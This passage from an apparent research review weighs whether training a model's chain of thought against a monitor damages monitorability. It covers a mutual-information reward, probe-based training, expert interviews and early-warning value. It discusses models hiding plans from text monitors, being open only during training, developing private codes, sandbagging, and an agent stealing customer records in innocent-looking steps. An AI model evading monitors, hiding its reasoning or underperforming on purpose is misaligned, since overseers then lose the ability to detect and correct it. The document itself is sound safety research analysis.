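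Supporters of training the chain of thought reply that good reasoning may be hard to get in high-stakes settings if developers never train on anything close to it. They suggest narrow interventions, scored by several strong and different measures, so that faking good reasoning would be harder for a model than adopting it. They concede that nobody yet knows how well this would work.

The MI reward seems to compromise only part of the held-out test. It doesn't favour clean-looking reasoning, so the absence of a bad plan can still count as evidence. Without MI training, a match between a model's reasoning and its actions is some evidence that the model thinks openly. After MI training, the match is no longer an independent sign of openness, because it may just mean that the training worked.

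A developer can recover some of this by keeping a copy of the model from before the added stage and comparing the two models' reasoning on the same prompts. The new model would still need to be tested, because the coding experiment changed the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning, so the old model's reasoning does not reliably predict the new model's decisions.

### Positions that accept some training

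*Should you train against the monitor?*, a short LessWrong post, considers training directly against the monitor, which is riskier than the MI reward. Its author thinks a developer that can deploy a mixture of models should "obviously sometimes" do this. If there could be only one model, the author is about 35% in favour, but calls this "not a robust opinion at all".

The author thinks that whether to train against the monitor depends on how much safety comes from monitoring and how much from the model's own alignment. Training against the monitor loses no safety if monitoring wasn't providing any, for example because people have already handed decisions over to AI systems. The author expects alignment to provide more of the safety as AI development reaches its most critical period, and would slowly start training against the monitor then.

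It is hard to know when that point has come. A developer who wants to rely on a model's alignment needs evidence of it, and the monitor is one of the main sources. Training against the monitor too early would damage the evidence that could justify relying on alignment. Deploying a mixture of models with and without this training partly avoids the problem, because the reasoning of the models without it could stay informative, though it would be evidence only about those models.

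The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, also allows for exceptions. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. Process supervision might make models safer, but it may require training the CoT. The Forum says future research could show that it is the right approach even if it makes the CoT less monitorable.

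AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), and they were more hopeful about training meant to help oversight. Many thought that, with enough effort, training models to be more open could become a central part of oversight as models lose the need to reason in text. Most of these methods are at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether the effects would carry over to real use, since a model might recognise when it is being trained and be open only then.

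This disagreement also applies to the MI method. Apart from two exam benchmarks in the compression experiment, the researchers tested each model on new prompts from the same kind of task it had trained on. They did not test whether a model would be less open when it believed training was over.

Leaving the CoT alone also has risks, because OpenAI expects CoTs to become harder to monitor as models scale. A developer who follows the usual advice could still lose the ability to monitor the CoT. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and choosing not to train the CoT is one of those decisions. Still, a CoT that slowly becomes less informative may be better than one that a bad intervention has made misleading. If a monitor finds little in a short or vague CoT, the overseer at least has a reason to look elsewhere.

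The MI paper has had little public discussion. Its LessWrong post had no comments when it first went up, so no one who advises against training the CoT had responded there to the claim that this reward is different.

### Can a signal survive training against it?

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests the more general worry that any signal used in training stops being useful for monitoring. It uses the output of an activation probe as the only training signal for better behaviour. The paper presents its results as evidence against the view, which it attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that interpretability signals should never be used in training.

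The harmfulness experiments work as follows:

1. The researchers fit a probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. It gives each token's activations a score $z$, with positive scores for harmful content.
2. The model writes its own responses and the probe scores them. Each token adds $\max(0, 1+z)$ to the loss, so a score of 0.5 costs 1.5 and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing.
3. An update lowers this loss. A penalty on changes to benign answers helps preserve the model's abilities.
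4. The researchers either leave the probe frozen or refit it on the same labelled responses, using the updated model's activations. Then the cycle repeats.

The experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model that never learned to refuse. With frozen probes, the models moved their activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary but kept complying with harmful requests. With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and the versions chosen for further tests kept at least 95% of the original models' performance on general benchmarks. A similar method made Qwen3-14B more honest.

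The trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as benign. This is safe, but it may not be what a developer would expect, and it isn't much like understanding a request and declining it. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said a "bomb" was an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

After training, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model, so training against a signal doesn't have to destroy the information behind it. But the old probe may no longer work, and fitting a new one requires labelled examples. Also, although a probe that separates known harmful text from benign text shows that the model still represents the difference, it might not detect a deception that nobody has labelled.

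The result gives only limited support to training the CoT, because a model that acts on a piece of information has to represent it somewhere in its activations but doesn't have to write it down. A refitted probe could therefore still find the information in the activations. But if training has removed a plan from the text and the model can carry it out without writing it down, updating a text monitor won't help it detect the plan there.

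The MI reward is a closer parallel to the updated probes because its probabilities come from the current model and so change as the model trains. The model therefore can't earn reward by fooling an outdated version of itself. But it could develop a code that only it can interpret, which is why Anwar and colleagues also add a frozen reference policy. The probe study doesn't test that combination.

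### What the reasoning adds to the output

Even if MI training does no harm, it is worth doing only if a better CoT helps an overseer who can also read the output. The recovery tests on code and on the support agent don't measure this, because the monitors in both tests saw the CoT but not the output.

In the coding test, the monitor caught about 37% of the recovered model's hacks. Suppose a second monitor, which reads only the code, catches 60%. If that 60% includes every hack the CoT monitor catches, reading the CoT adds nothing. If the two monitors catch entirely different hacks, together they catch 97%. If they catch hacks independently, the total is about 75%, so reading the CoT adds about 15 percentage points. Any extra false alarms would count against that gain.

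The support agent is a clearer case, because an overseer could catch a denial by comparing the answer with the internal records in the system prompt, without reading the reasoning. The rise in recall from 39.5% to 93.1% is good evidence that the reasoning became more open, but it isn't evidence that a company overseeing its own support agent would catch that many more lies.

Other work suggests that the CoT gives monitors useful information. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the CoT generally did better than action-only monitors. Access to the CoT also helped weak monitors benefit more from extra computing time, which matters for overseeing models that are more capable than their monitors. Testing whether the MI stage increases the CoT's advantage would require comparing monitors that read the output, the CoT or both, at the same false-positive rate, before and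 after training.

The CoT also comes before the output, so a monitor that reads it can flag harm sooner. This adds little protection when the harm is obvious from the output, because a developer can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or an agent's command before it runs.

Early warning is more useful when no single action looks harmful. Suppose an agent plans to steal customer records. It reads a database, compresses a file and uploads it to a server, which could all be part of an ordinary backup. An overseer who sees only the actions may not recognize the theft until the upload is complete. If the agent writes its plan in the CoT, an overseer who reads it could recognize the theft before the first step. Taylor and colleagues make a related point when they call action-only monitoring a floor for oversight, useful where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but not sufficient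 by itself.

Deliberate underperformance is another such case. A wrong answer given on purpose can look exactly like an honest mistake, so the overseer may learn nothing more from the output. The CoT might reveal the difference if the model writes down its motive, but the MI reward may not encourage this, because a CoT that states the wrong answer in advance already predicts the output.

Anwar and colleagues come closest to testing early warning in their experiment on harmful requests, where monitors got better at predicting a response from unfinished reasoning. But those were single chat responses, which a developer could read before sending. A better test would use agents on long tasks and measure how many steps before the first irreversible action a monitor raises the alarm, with and without access to the CoT.
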